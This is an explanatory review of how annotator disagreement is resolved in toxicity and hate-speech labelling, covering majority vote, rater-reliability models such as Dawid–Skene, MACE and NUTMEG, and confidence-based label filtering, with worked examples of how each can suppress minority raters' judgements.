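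**Any flag.** Recording "toxic" whenever one rater flags a comment protects people who see harm that others miss, but it also turns every mistaken flag into a label. If each rater wrongly flags one harmless comment in fifty, five raters will flag almost 10% of harmless comments. Under majority vote, fewer than one in 10,000 would get the wrong label. The rule also helps only dissenters who see more harm than the majority. If a queer rater recognises a reclaimed slur and chooses "not hateful", one flag from another rater overrides her, even if the other three agree with her. In ModelCitizens, outsiders rated content about LGBTQ+ people as more toxic than insiders did, and this rule would have pushed the labels further above the insiders' ratings.

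**Expert decision.** The last row of the table assumes that experts are as divided as the raters, so one expert in five would flag the comment. As panels grow, nearly every comment becomes contested and the result approaches 20%, the chance that an expert would flag the comment. If a project has only one expert, that person's standard applies throughout. With five raters, the comment is labelled "toxic" 67.2% of the time if the expert considers it toxic and 0.03% of the time if not.

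*Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech on TikTok, had an expert relabel 120 items without seeing the crowd's labels. The expert matched the majority on 96.3% of unanimous items but only 71.8% of split ones. Letting the expert decide would have changed more than a quarter of the labels on split items. It would not necessarily have favored raters who saw more hate, because the expert used the anti-immigrant label slightly less often than the crowd did.

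A project can also let raters discuss contested items. In *On the Role of Speech Data in Reducing Toxicity Detection Bias* (2024), each rater reviewed the majority labels and marked any they disagreed with. The group then discussed those and could record "No consensus" if they still disagreed. This lets an outvoted rater explain a reference that the others missed, but it takes time and may put pressure on the dissenter. In four out of five three-rater panels that split over the example comment, the dissenter is the person who flagged it.

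Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018), in *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, tried to limit that pressure. Crowd workers using pseudonyms discussed whether a text was sarcastic or whether it expressed a certain factual relation, in groups of three with exactly one dissenter. After two rounds of discussion, each worker chose a label again or marked the case "irresolvable", without seeing the others' new answers. Workers with few disputes got extra texts to label, so nobody could save effort by agreeing at the start. The process took four stages at hourly intervals, with reminders and bonuses to bring people back. Discussion could make answers more accurate, but whether it settled a case depended partly on why the workers had disagreed and how divided they were.

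**Discarding contested items** shrinks the dataset and removes most of the minority view from what remains, even though the rule looks neutral because neither side wins. If the example comment has three raters and survives, it is 64 times as likely to carry a unanimous "not toxic" as a unanimous "toxic".

Dehghan, Sen and Yanikoglu (2025), in *Dealing with Annotator Disagreement in Hate Speech Classification*, measured the effect on a classifier using 11,021 Turkish tweets with three raters each. They scored the classifier with macro F1, which combines precision and recall for each class and then averages the results across classes. The table shows scores from 0 to 100 for the task of classifying tweets as hateful or not.

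| Training data | Test: full agreement only | Test: clear majorities included |
|---|---|---|
| Full agreement only | 88.0 | 73.2 |
| Clear majorities included | 85.1 | 83.2 |

A developer who discarded contested tweets from both training and test data would report a score of 88.0 and miss the 73.2 on the harder test, which includes those tweets. Adding the majority-decided tweets to the training data lowered the score on the easy test by three points and raised it on the harder one by ten. Part of that gain came from having more hateful tweets to learn from, since raters agreed most often on harmless ones. The harder test also treats the majority label as correct, so a higher score doesn't mean that the classifier learned anything from the outvoted raters.

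Other evidence on discarding is mixed. *Agreeing to Disagree* (2021) found that offensive tweets with low agreement were still useful for training and that their labels were not random. *Predicting worker disagreement for more effective crowd labeling* reports that removing contested tweets improved a sentiment classifier, while buying more labels for them did not. Removal may help when disagreement comes mostly from confusing text, but it leaves the classifier with no examples of the disputes that moderators have to settle.

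### What published datasets do

Wang and colleagues surveyed 135 hate speech datasets and found that majority vote was the most common rule for resolving disagreements, well ahead of adding raters, discarding data or holding meetings. Twelve datasets use other rules, such as letting ties go to the hateful label or setting a different threshold for it. Nearly a quarter of the datasets (31) have no documented method for resolving disagreements. Some datasets use more than one method, so the categories overlap.

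Many projects can't settle contested items by majority vote. Most datasets that give each item to only some of their raters use two raters per item, and when those two disagree, there is no majority. Two raters would disagree about the example comment 32% of the time.

Wang and colleagues point out that majority voting assumes that a correct label exists and is worth having, and that agreement among raters reveals it. The first assumption fits prescriptive labelling but not descriptive labelling. Prabhakaran and colleagues note that most datasets come with only the final labels. Later users therefore often can't undo a majority vote.

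### Rare classes in sexism labels

With more than two labels, a majority vote can nearly eliminate a class that raters do use. Pandya, Moosavi and Maynard (2024) studied this in two sexism datasets in *Exploring the Influence of Label Aggregation on Minority Voices*. EDOS contains 20,000 posts from Gab and Reddit, with three raters each, and sorts sexist posts into eleven classes. The other dataset, which they call GE, contains tweets with five crowd raters each and labels them only as sexist or not. They compared the majority label with the label that the fewest raters chose and, for EDOS, with an expert's label. They did not look at who the outvoted raters were, so "minority" here means only the smaller side of a vote.

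Five EDOS classes are harder to spot: threats, dehumanisation, backhanded compliments, condescending explanations and support for mistreating individual women. Together they made up 10.88% of majority labels, 12.02% of expert labels and 26.13% of fewest-votes labels. One post joked that a woman who drove into a garage door showed women's talent for stunt work. The majority label was "descriptive attack" and the outvoted one was "backhanded compliment". Both labels fit, but raters could choose only one, and most tend to pick the more obvious class.

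The 26.13% figure overstates what the vote removed, because a rule that selects the least popular label favours any class that raters seldom choose, including classes they choose by mistake. The expert's figure is a better comparison and is only about one percentage point above the majority's.

The losses grew when Pandya and colleagues trained two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, on the majority labels. Condescending explanations made up 3.28% of the majority labels in the test data but only 0.15% of each model's predictions. The share labelled as support for mistreating individual women fell from 2.82% to 0.81% with BERT and 0.68% with RoBERTa. A model trained on few examples of a class makes fewer errors by predicting a more common one, so even a small loss in the labels can remove a class almost entirely from the predictions.

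Reversing the vote did not work either. In the GE dataset, all five raters agreed on 66% of the tweets, so giving each tweet the label with the fewest votes changed the other 34%. The share labelled sexist rose only from 31.5% to 34.3%, which implies that about 18 tweets in 100 switched to "sexist" and about 16 switched to "not sexist". Outvoted raters were therefore almost as likely to be the more lenient side as the more sensitive one. RoBERTa called 28.3% of tweets sexist when trained on majority labels and 48.6% when trained on fewest-votes labels, so a moderation system built on the latter would probably remove many more harmless tweets.

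An expert reviewed 100 contested posts from each dataset to find out how many outvoted labels were mistakes, counting a disagreement as valid if a reason could justify it. The expert judged 69% of the disagreements in GE and 76% of those in EDOS to be valid. GPT-3.5's judgements matched the expert's 87% of the time, but its prompt invited it to explain why a label was valid, and models can usually produce a reason. Most valid disagreements in EDOS came from raters choosing different classes that both fit. Letting raters choose several classes would keep those judgements without changing the voting rule.

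HateXplain, a dataset of posts labelled hate speech, offensive or normal, has a similar problem. Muhumuza and colleagues found that raters split only between "hate speech" and "offensive" on 42.6% of the contested test posts. A BERT model trained on majority labels matched the majority on 80% of unanimous posts but only 58% of contested ones. Some of this gap is unavoidable, because three other raters might have produced a different majority. But when the model disagreed with the majority on posts split between "hate speech" and "offensive", it still gave its answer an average probability of 0.71.

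### When majority vote is the best rule

Majority vote is easy to compute, needs no information about the raters and stops one careless or malicious person from deciding a label. Under certain conditions, no other rule does better. *The Majority Vote Paradigm Shift* (Purificato, Bucarelli and colleagues, 2026) compares it with an ideal rule that is given how often raters err and how common each label is, and always picks the more probable label.

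In the simplest case, items have one of two true labels and every rater is wrong with the same probability e, which is below one half. If a share s of the items is truly toxic, majority vote always gives the same answer as the ideal rule exactly when

e < s < 1 − e

The condition follows from considering a one-vote majority. Before anyone votes, the odds that a comment is toxic are s/(1 − s). Each "toxic" vote multiplies the odds by (1 − e)/e and each "not toxic" vote divides them by the same amount, so opposing votes cancel. A one-vote majority for "toxic" therefore multiplies the original odds by (1 − e)/e, and the result favours "toxic" only if s is greater than e. The same reasoning for a one-vote majority for "not toxic" gives the upper limit on s.

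Suppose three raters each err 10% of the time. If 30% of the comments are toxic, majority vote is optimal. If only 5% are toxic, a comment voted "toxic" two to one has only a 32% chance of being toxic, so the ideal rule would label it non-toxic. This matters in practice because hate is rare in random samples, although projects that search for hateful posts collect a higher share of them. In a simulation by Purificato and colleagues with a 30% error rate and an 80–20 split between labels, majority vote was right 78.6% of the time and the ideal rule 84.1%. With a 10% error rate and an even split, both were right 97.1% of the time.

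The proof needs several assumptions, and differing standards undermine most of them:

- **One true label.** Descriptive labelling doesn't assume one, though the vote can still estimate what most of the pool thinks, and more raters make that estimate more reliable.
- **The same error rates for all raters.** Someone with a stricter standard will depart from the majority on one kind of post nearly every time and hardly ever on the rest. Purificato and colleagues extend the result to small variations in reliability and to some cases with two groups of raters, but even there each group has fixed error rates.
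- **Raters who do better than chance.** This fails on posts that most of the pool misunderstands, such as the banned comment that only a fifth of raters recognised.
- **Independent errors.** The binomial formula treats each vote as separate evidence. Four raters who have never heard of an old accusation against gay men will miss it for the same reason, so their four votes tell the project little more than one would.
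- **Two labels and equal costs.** The extension to more labels requires errors to be spread evenly among them, but HateXplain's disputes cluster between two of its three labels. The proof also counts a missed threat and a wrongly removed joke as equally bad.

Good average accuracy can hide these failures. Suppose 100 comments each have a correct label under a policy. Raters are right 95% of the time on 90 of them, but only 20% of the time on the other ten, which use coded language about one group. Average accuracy is 87.5%, so a developer who checks the condition with a single error rate of 12.5% will find majority vote optimal whenever between 12.5% and 87.5% of the comments are toxic. The expected number of correct labels is 87.5 with one rater, 90.4 with three, 90.5 with five and 90.1 with eleven. Eleven raters cost more than twice as much as five and produce slightly worse labels, with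 nearly all the remaining errors in the ten coded comments. Weighting votes by reliability could help if the project knew which raters understood the code, but it couldn't identify them by how often they agree with everyone else.

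## Weighting or removing raters by estimated reliability

A majority vote counts a random click as much as a careful judgement, so many projects estimate how reliable each rater is, then give less weight to raters with low estimates or delete their labels. A project with correct labels for enough comments could check each rater's labels against them. Most projects have only the votes, so they must estimate both the correct labels and the raters' reliability from those votes.

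### The Dawid–Skene model

Dawid and Skene (1979) developed the classic method for estimating rater reliability in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*. They designed it for patient records, where doctors sometimes recorded different answers and the true answer was unknown. Their model assumes that every item has one hidden true label and that each label has a certain prevalence. Each rater has an error table giving the probability of each answer for each true label.

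Passonneau and Carpenter (2014), in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, work through an example with three raters. Applied to comments, their numbers look like this:

| Rater | Says "toxic" if the comment is toxic | Says "toxic" if it is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| A | 75% | 40% |
| B | 65% | 30% |
| C | 90% | 20% |

Suppose 20% of comments are toxic, and A and B call a comment toxic while C does not. For each possible true label, the model multiplies its prevalence by the probability of the three votes:

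toxic: 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.10 = 0.00975

not toxic: 0.8 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.0768

The probability that the comment is toxic is 0.00975 / (0.00975 + 0.0768), or 11%, even though two of the three raters labeled it toxic. If half of all comments were toxic, the probability would still be only 34%, because A and B raise so many false alarms.

In practice nobody has the error tables at the start. The model finds them by expectation maximisation (EM), which alternates between two estimates:

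1. Guess each comment's label, for example by majority vote.
2. Compare each rater's labels with the guesses and fill in the error tables.
3. Use the tables to recalculate the labels.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the results settle.

Dawid and Skene called EM a "slow but sure" procedure. *Towards Good Practices for Efficiently Annotating Large-Scale Image Classification Datasets* (2021) simplifies it by keeping only the most likely label at each step, whereas full EM carries the probabilities forward. *DAiSEE* (2016), a dataset of videos labelled for boredom and engagement, uses a version that stops after a set number of rounds.

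Error tables handle some bad raters very well. If a rater answers "toxic" 90% of the time whatever the comment, both rows of their table are identical and their vote has no effect on the result. A strict rater may often disagree with the majority, but her votes are still useful because a comment she calls harmless almost certainly is.

Correcting for strictness makes sense in prescriptive but not descriptive labelling. Xu and Jurgens point out that these models treat all disagreement as noise around a single true label, so they represent a rater's different opinion as an error rate.

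### Three dissenters out of ten

Suppose ten raters label the same 100 comments and agree on 80 of them, apart from a few mistakes. The other 20 contain a coded insult. Three raters recognise it and choose "toxic", while the other seven see nothing wrong. The majority label for those 20 is therefore "not toxic". Measured against the majority labels, the three raters are about 80% accurate and the seven about 98%.

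Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, discuss the best way to weight such votes when the two labels are equally common, raters err independently and each rater's accuracy p is known. The weight is the log-odds of being right:

weight = ln(p / (1 − p))

This gives each dissenter a weight of 1.39 and each of the others 3.89. The project now assigns three raters to each new comment. One comment containing the coded insult goes to two of the dissenters and one other rater. A majority vote would label it "toxic", but the weighted vote labels it "not toxic" because the two dissenters' combined weight, 2.77 before rounding, is less than the other rater's 3.89.

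If the project draws its three raters at random from the ten, at least two are dissenters on 18.3% of panels, and all three are dissenters on 0.8%. Weighting therefore cuts the share of coded insults labelled "toxic" from 18.3% to 0.8%. If a written policy bans the insult, the raters with the lowest reliability scores are the only ones who applied the policy correctly.

Three careless raters who each misclick on 20 random comments would get the same score. Leaving the occasional slips aside, the two cases compare as follows:

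| | Shared dissent | Careless clicking |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the majority label | 80% | 80% |
| Weight of each vote | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| Agreement between two of the three | 100% | 68% |
| Comments on which all three are outvoted | 20 | about 1 |

The votes contain enough information to separate these cases, but reducing them to a single accuracy figure per rater discards it. Even the full pattern of votes shows only that the three raters share a reason for their answers, which could be that they all misunderstand the same word.

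The weights also depend on the raters' errors being independent, an assumption Berend and Kontorovich single out as the truly restrictive one. The assumption fails here, as it did for majority vote, because all seven raters miss the insult for the same reason.

When raters are weighted using a full error table, dissenters lose influence mainly on the label in dispute. Suppose the majority labels 30 of the 100 comments toxic. The dissenters label those 30 toxic too, along with 20 of the remaining 70, which gives them a false-alarm rate of 29%. If they recognise 98% of toxic comments, a "not toxic" vote from one of them divides the odds of toxicity by about 36, while a "toxic" vote multiplies the odds by only 3.4. Two such "toxic" votes are still outweighed by a "not toxic" vote from one of the other seven raters, which divides the odds by 49.

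The alternating estimates can lower the dissenters' scores further even if no one changes a vote. Suppose each comment goes to a panel of three of the ten raters from the start, and a fifth of the comments contain the coded insult. Ignoring accidental errors, a dissenter matches the majority label 88.3% of the time, because she sometimes shares a panel with another dissenter, and the other raters match it 98.3% of the time. Under the weights these scores produce, two dissenters together count slightly less than one other rater (4.05 against 4.08). In the next round, comments with the insult are labeled "toxic" only when all three panel members are dissenters, and each dissenter's score drops to 80.6%.

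The weighting formula can also change the outcome. A rater who has labelled ten comments and matched the estimated label on all of them has an estimated accuracy of 100%, which gives an infinite log-odds weight. For small samples, Berend and Kontorovich analyse a safer weight, p − ½, where p is the rater's estimated accuracy. With this formula, a rater with 98% accuracy has a weight of 0.48 and two dissenters with 80% accuracy have 0.30 each, so the dissenters, who lose under log-odds weights, win by 0.60 to 0.48.

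### MACE, CrowdTruth and average kappa

*Learning Whom to Trust with MACE* (Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2013) presents Multi-Annotator Competence Estimation (MACE), a model which assumes that a rater either gives the correct label or "spams", meaning that the answer has nothing to do with the item. The competence parameter is the probability that the rater is not spamming on a given item. Other parameters describe what the rater does when spamming, such as always choosing the first option. The model treats any label that differs from the true one as spam, even if the rater considered it carefully.

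Hovy and colleagues tested MACE on three language tasks with expert answers: whether one sentence follows from another, which of two events came first, and which sense of a word a sentence uses. The best version's competence scores correlated with the raters' true accuracy at 0.90 to 0.91, compared with 0.13 to 0.80 for average kappa. MACE's labels were 93% accurate on the first task and 94% on the second, compared with 90% and 93% for majority vote. Both methods reached 99% on the third. In simulations where many of the 20 raters clicked at random or always chose the same answer, MACE needed fewer good raters than majority vote to recover the correct labels. These are fair tests of finding bad work, but they don't cover raters who deliberately depart from the expected answer.

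CrowdTruth tries not to blame raters for ambiguous items. In the version that Dumitrache, Inel and colleagues (2018), in *CrowdTruth 2.0*, describe, a worker quality score is the product of two numbers:

worker quality = agreement with individual raters × agreement with the other raters' combined votes

Both measures are averages over the items the rater labelled, with more weight on items that have more agreement. The item scores in turn give more weight to raters with high quality scores. All scores start at 1, and the method recalculates them until they settle. When raters choose one label each, two raters' agreement on an item is 1 if their labels match and 0 if they don't.

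*Finding the Ground-Truth from Multiple Labellers* (2021) gives the example of 20 raters who split 19 to 1 on an item. The lone rater's score falls sharply because the item looks clear. In the first round, an item's score is the share of pairs of raters who agree, which is 0.90 for a 19–1 split and 0.47 for a 10–10 split. Dissent on the 19–1 item therefore counts about twice as much against a rater as dissent on the 10–10 item.

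This protects raters who take a side on a comment that divides the whole pool. It does little for the one rater in 20 who recognises a coded insult, because the 19 who miss it make the comment look unambiguous. Dumitrache and colleagues suggest that agreement between individual raters can reveal "communities of thought". But the quality score averages a rater's agreement with everyone who rated the same items, so members of a small community can agree perfectly with each other and still score low.

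A kappa filter calculates a rater's Cohen's kappa with every other rater, averages the results and removes the raters with the lowest averages. In the example with 30 toxic majority labels, the three dissenters average 0.69 and the other seven raters average 0.87. Removing the bottom 30% removes all three dissenters, and the remaining raters agree perfectly. Hovy and colleagues warn that this kind of filtering has no natural stopping point, since removing the worst outlier always improves agreement until only one rater remains.

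Kappa has other weaknesses as a measure of individual quality. Passonneau and Carpenter note that two raters who make the same mistake count as agreeing. Kappa also falls when one label is rare. If 5% of comments are toxic, two raters who are each right 90% of the time have a kappa of only about 0.25.

### Weighted votes on toxicity data

Weighting has shown little advantage over majority vote on toxicity labels. *Fairness and Bias in Truth Discovery Algorithms* (Lazier, Thirmuruganathan and Anahideh, 2023) compared majority vote with Dawid–Skene and a related model on toxicity labels and on predictions of whether defendants would reoffend. Neither model was substantially better than majority vote when raters were biased. Raters could also be both accurate and biased, so removing the biased ones could make other labels worse.

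Singer, Gruffaz and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints*, found that majority vote did better than Dawid–Skene on 5,000 comments from Jigsaw's toxicity data. It also beat a weighting method that estimated raters' error rates from correct labels. They attribute this to the raters being highly reliable and often labelling only a few comments each. For a rater with 20 labels, an estimated accuracy of 80% has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points, so a weight based on it is very imprecise. CROWDLAB addresses sparse labels by treating a classifier's prediction as one more rater's vote.

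Both studies define bias in terms of the people being judged. Singer and colleagues, for example, compare how often the final label is "toxic" for comments that do and don't mention a discriminated group. Equalising these rates changes some labels, but it doesn't restore the judgements of outvoted or minority-group raters.

### What spam filters remove

Testing whether a filter removes spammers or dissenters requires a dataset that still includes the labels from known spammers, and few datasets do. Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, considered 22 datasets and could use only two. In many of the others, spammers had never been identified or their labels were no longer available, and in a few, only one rater had been removed.

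The first usable dataset, DICES-350, contains safety ratings of conversational AI. The second is a survey of workers on the crowdwork site Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) about their experiences there. In both datasets, every rater answered every item.

| | DICES-350 | MTurk survey |
|---|---|---|
| Items | 350 | 16 |
| Answer scale | 3 points | 7 points |
| Raters | 123 | 207 |
| Marked as spam | 19 | 40 |
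| Labels | 43,050 | 3,312 |
| Accuracy if nobody is removed | 84.6% | 80.7% |

The last row shows the share of raters that a project would classify correctly by treating everyone as genuine. A filter beats this figure only if more than half of the raters it removes are spammers. The original projects marked spammers using several kinds of evidence, including attention checks, and these marks may contain mistakes.

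Fleisig and colleagues ranked raters by MACE competence, CrowdTruth worker quality or average kappa, with a random ranking as a control, and then removed increasing shares of them from the bottom. On DICES-350, MACE and kappa did better than removing no one only when they removed fewer than 10% of raters, and they did best at 2–4%. CrowdTruth and random removal soon did worse than removing no one. On the MTurk survey, no method did better than removing no one, so at least half of the removed raters were genuine at every level of removal.

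The three filters also narrowed the range of opinion. The study measured this with entropy, which is highest when an item's labels are spread evenly over the possible answers and zero when they are all the same. Entropy generally fell as the filters removed more raters, and it fell fastest with CrowdTruth. The standard deviation of the labels fell with all three filters on the MTurk survey, but on DICES-350 it fell only with CrowdTruth.

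Less variety would be an improvement if it came from removing random clicks. To check this, Fleisig and colleagues compared each item's average label after filtering with the average among raters not marked as spam. Every method eventually widened the gap between the two averages. On the survey, the gap changed little until a method had removed about 5% of the raters, then grew. On DICES-350, CrowdTruth widened it much faster than the other methods.

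The problem is partly that most spammers in the two datasets had scores and answer patterns within the normal range for genuine raters. The ones who stood out, most visibly on DICES-350, gave nearly the same answer every time.

Experiments with artificial spammers tested kappa, CrowdTruth and MACE on two datasets, DICES-350 and a survey. When the spammers answered at random, all three methods beat the do-nothing baseline on both datasets, and kappa did best on DICES-350. When the spammers always gave the dataset's most common answer, kappa and CrowdTruth failed on both datasets because the spammers agreed with many other raters. MACE identified these spammers perfectly on DICES-350 but failed on the survey, where the same answer was the most common one for most questions, so spammers who repeated it appeared competent.

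Fleisig and colleagues advise removing fewer than 5% of raters on the basis of their labels. That means at most six people in DICES-350 and ten in the survey, so even a perfect ranking would leave 13 spammers in the first and 30 in the second. The limit protects genuine raters but leaves most of the spam in place. It may still be too high for ordinary moderation data, where three or five raters per comment give far less evidence about each person than these datasets did.

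The experiments measured the loss of unusual answers, regardless of who gave them, but not how many of the genuine raters who were removed belonged to social minorities.

### A true label for each group

*NUTMEG* extends MACE to estimate a separate true label for each group of raters, since groups may hold different views. In the model, a rater who isn't spamming gives their own group's label, so disagreeing with the majority no longer lowers a rater's competence score if their group shares the dissent. In the ten-rater example, the three dissenters could all score highly if they belonged to a group that the project had recorded.

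The main simulation used 150 raters, 80% in a majority group and 20% in a minority group, and 500 items with five labels each. The groups held opposite views on some items, and raters answered at random part of the time. As the share of divisive items grew, majority vote, Dawid–Skene and MACE recovered fewer of the minority's true labels, while NUTMEG recovered most of them with little loss of accuracy for the majority. NUTMEG's estimates of rater competence correlated with true competence at 0.81 on average, compared with 0.58 for MACE. Raising the spam rate from zero to 25% lowered NUTMEG's accuracy on the minority's labels by 4.22% on average.

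NUTMEG works poorly when too few minority-group raters label each item. When the minority made up 30% of raters, five labels per item were enough for 92% accuracy on that group's views. With a 10% minority, NUTMEG would have needed more than 15 labels per item to reach the same accuracy. At that percentage, a random set of 15 raters has about a 21% chance of including nobody from the minority group.

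When nobody from a group has labelled an item, NUTMEG can estimate the group's view by averaging its labels on items that the other groups labelled the same way. This works if the group's opinions on those items predict its opinion on the missing one. It works poorly for coded insults, because if the majority calls such a comment harmless, the estimate comes from other comments that the majority called harmless, and most of those probably contain no code. Money is better spent on having members of the group label the relevant comments than on adding raters at random.

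On real ratings, classifiers trained on NUTMEG's labels predicted each group's spread of politeness ratings better than classifiers trained on majority labels, MACE labels or every rater's own labels. For offensiveness, no method was significantly better than another. The test left out groups that supplied 5% or less of the ratings, the groups most likely to be outvoted.

The simulation suited NUTMEG because every member of a group had the same underlying opinion. Real communities disagree internally, as the Black, queer and female raters did in the study of reclaimed slurs. If a rater disagrees with her own group, NUTMEG still counts her considered judgement as spam, as MACE does. It also overestimates disagreement between groups when there is very little, so a difference in its output doesn't prove that their views differ.

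### Checks that don't depend on agreement

Tonneau and colleagues hid four clear-cut tweets in each batch as an attention test. Someone choosing between two labels at random passes four such items 6% of the time. Someone who always clicks "not hateful" passes every time if all four are harmless, so the test needs examples of both labels. A careful rater who slips on 2% of items will get at least one of the four wrong about 8% of the time, so after a single failure it makes more sense to check the batch than to remove the rater.

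The test's fairness depends on its items. If they come from the 80 comments on which all ten raters agreed, the three dissenters pass as often as everyone else. If a developer uses one of the 20 coded insults and treats the majority label as correct, the dissenters fail because they recognised the insult. Developers can avoid this problem by writing the required label into the item, but that tests only whether the rater is reading.

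Known answers can also correct the reliability scores. Hovy and colleagues let users give MACE the right labels for some items, so the model estimates only the raters' competence on those items. If experts applied the written policy to the ten-rater example and confirmed that the 20 coded comments are toxic, the dissenters' accuracy would rise to about 98%, the others' would fall to about 80%, and the weights would swap. This doesn't work for descriptive labels.

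Reliability can also be estimated from how raters behave while labelling. *CrowdED and CREX* describes earlier work that used the time a worker spent on a task, the number of clicks and the distance the mouse travelled. These measures don't depend on which label the person chose. A rater who answers before anyone could have read the comment is a good candidate for removal. Comparing raters with the average time is riskier, since someone who recognises an insult at once may answer faster than people who have to work it out, and a second-language reader may take longer. Timing also misses spammers who wait before clicking.

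In a balanced sample, giving the same answer repeatedly is a useful warning sign that a rater is unreliable, judging by the identifiable spammers in DICES-350. It is very weak evidence in a random sample of tweets, where "not hateful" is nearly always the right answer.

Fleisig and colleagues recommend supplementing the evidence from labels with test questions, timing and workers' past acceptance rates, although their experiments didn't test these signals separately. They also note that genuine raters can fail attention checks for innocent reasons. Acceptance rates need particular care because some requesters reject work that departs from the majority, so a low rate may reflect the same dissent that the project is trying to keep. None of these checks will catch a careful rater who misunderstands a slang term.

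## Filtering labels by model confidence and ensemble agreement

Confidence filters score each label separately, using the probability that a classifier trained on the labels assigns to it. They can therefore flag a single mistake by a careful rater, which a reliability score can't do because it rates the person across everything they labelled. Most confidence filters don't need annotator IDs, so they also work on datasets that provide only one label per item.

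The method relies on labelling mistakes being scattered. If one rater clicks "toxic" on a birthday greeting, hundreds of similar greetings are still labelled "not toxic", and a classifier trained on them gives the mistaken label a low probability. But it also gives a low probability to a considered judgement that few raters share.

### Twenty percent dissent and twenty percent error

Take a coded insult that 20% of a rater pool calls "toxic" and 80% calls "not toxic". The classifier sees the text but not who is rating it. If each rating is a separate training example and p is the probability that the classifier gives to "toxic", its average loss on these comments is

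L(p) = −0.2 log p − 0.8 log(1 − p)

The loss is lowest at p = 0.2, where 0.2/p = 0.8/(1 − p). A well-trained classifier therefore gives "toxic" a probability of about 0.2 on every comment of this kind.

A filter that drops all labels with a probability under 0.3 removes every "toxic" label on these comments and keeps every "not toxic" one. With only "not toxic" labels left, the loss becomes −log(1 − p), and retraining pushes the prediction towards zero. Where hateful posts are rare, a score of 0.2 may be high enough to send a comment to a human reviewer, but a score near zero is too low.

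Now suppose instead that the 20% are all misclicks, on a kind of comment that the whole pool finds harmless.

| | A fifth of raters object | Everyone misclicks one time in five |
|---|---|---|
| Share of "toxic" labels | 20% | 20% |
| Classifier's prediction | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Labels dropped below 0.3 | every "toxic" label | every "toxic" label |
| Prediction after retraining | near 0 | near 0 |
| What the filter removed | considered judgements | errors |

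A bigger classifier or a better threshold can't separate misclicks from a minority view when both produce the same labels on the same texts, because any calculation that uses only texts and labels gives the same result. Rater IDs, which a filter limited to texts and labels doesn't use, would reveal the difference, since a rater who misclicks one time in five has only a 0.03% chance of mislabeling five comments in a row as toxic.

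Taking a majority vote before filtering loses the minority labels in two steps. With three raters per comment, the vote labels 10.4% of the coded insults "toxic", so the classifier learns a probability of 0.104 instead of 0.2. The filter then removes the remaining "toxic" labels.

### Confident learning

In *Confident Learning*, Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019) replace the fixed threshold with a separate one for each label. Their method uses the recorded labels and a classifier's held-out predictions. They split the data into four parts, called folds, train on three, predict the fourth, and repeat until every example has a prediction from a model that wasn't trained on it. The predictions must be held out because a large network can memorise its training labels and give even the wrong ones a high probability. If a dataset lists a comment several times with different raters' labels, all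 the copies have to go into the same fold.

The threshold for a label j is the average probability that the model gives to j on examples with that label:

t_j = average of p(j | x) over all examples x labelled j

For each example, the method then finds the labels whose predicted probability reaches the threshold for that label. If the most probable of these differs from the recorded label, the method flags the recorded label as a likely error. The developer can remove every example with a flagged label, or use the counts from this comparison to estimate how many labels in each class are wrong and remove that many examples, starting with those whose recorded labels are least probable. The developer then trains the final model on the remaining examples, giving extra weight to classes that lost some.

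An invented set of 10,000 ratings shows how this treats the coded insults:

| Kind of comment | Ratings | Share rated "toxic" | Predicted probability of "toxic" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openly abusive | 2,000 | 95% | 0.95 |
| Harmless | 7,000 | 2% | 0.02 |
| Coded insult | 1,000 | 20% | 0.20 |

The thresholds are 0.82 for "toxic" and 0.95 for "not toxic". On harmless comments, the classifier gives "not toxic" a probability of 0.98, which is above the threshold, so the method flags the 140 "toxic" labels there. On coded insults, it gives "not toxic" only 0.80, so the method keeps the 200 "toxic" labels. The variant that deletes an estimated number of labels would remove 154 "toxic" labels, including about 14 on coded insults. Confident learning therefore removes far fewer of these dissenting labels than the fixed cut-off at 0.3, but it would treat the 200 labels the same way if they were misclicks.

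However, this protection works only if the classifier distinguishes coded insults from harmless comments. If it doesn't, it predicts the same probability of "toxic" for both, about 0.04. The probability of "not toxic" is then 0.958, above the threshold of 0.946, so the method flags all 340 "toxic" labels, including the 200 from raters who understood the insult. This failure is most likely when a code is rare and few raters know it.

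Northcutt and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, their method finds all the wrong labels and no others. The proof assumes that every example has one true label and that the chance of a mistake depends only on that label, not on the example itself. They consider this reasonable for photographs, where people are more likely to mistake a leopard for a jaguar than for a bathtub. In moderation, it would mean that every truly harmless comment is equally likely to be labeled toxic. If 2% of annotators label one kind of comment toxic and 20% label coded insults toxic, the assumption fails when both kinds are harmless. If the coded insults are toxic, most annotators are wrong about them.

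Some flagged labels are debatable even for photographs. In ImageNet, a large image dataset, the method estimated that 645 pictures of missiles were mislabeled "projectile". A missile is a projectile, so the problem is partly that the list of labels forced people to choose between the two.

### Data maps and label correction

Data maps, which *Dataset Cartography* (2020) introduced, use the course of training instead of held-out predictions. A model usually goes through its training data several times, and each pass is called an epoch. After every epoch e, the developer records the probability p_e that the model gives to an example's recorded label. Over E epochs,

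confidence = (1/E) Σ p_e

variability = √[(1/E) Σ (p_e − confidence)²]

Each example becomes a point on a map, with confidence and variability as its coordinates. Examples with high confidence and low variability are easy to learn. When both are low, the model has consistently given the label a low probability. Anand, Mokhberian and colleagues (2024) note in *Don't Blame the Data, Blame the Model* that earlier work linked these examples to wrong labels. Developers can review or remove them.

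A "toxic" label on a coded insult would probably also have low confidence and low variability. If the model assigns the label probabilities of 0.45, 0.30, 0.22, 0.20 and 0.20 over five epochs as it converges on the annotator pool's average, the label's confidence is 0.27 and its variability is 0.10.

Other filters rewrite suspicious labels during training. They use the loss, −log p, which is high when the model's confidence in a label is low, and split the labels into a low-loss and a high-loss cluster. Each label gets a weight w, the estimated probability that it is wrong given its loss, and the training target becomes

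new label = (1 − w) × recorded label + w × model's prediction

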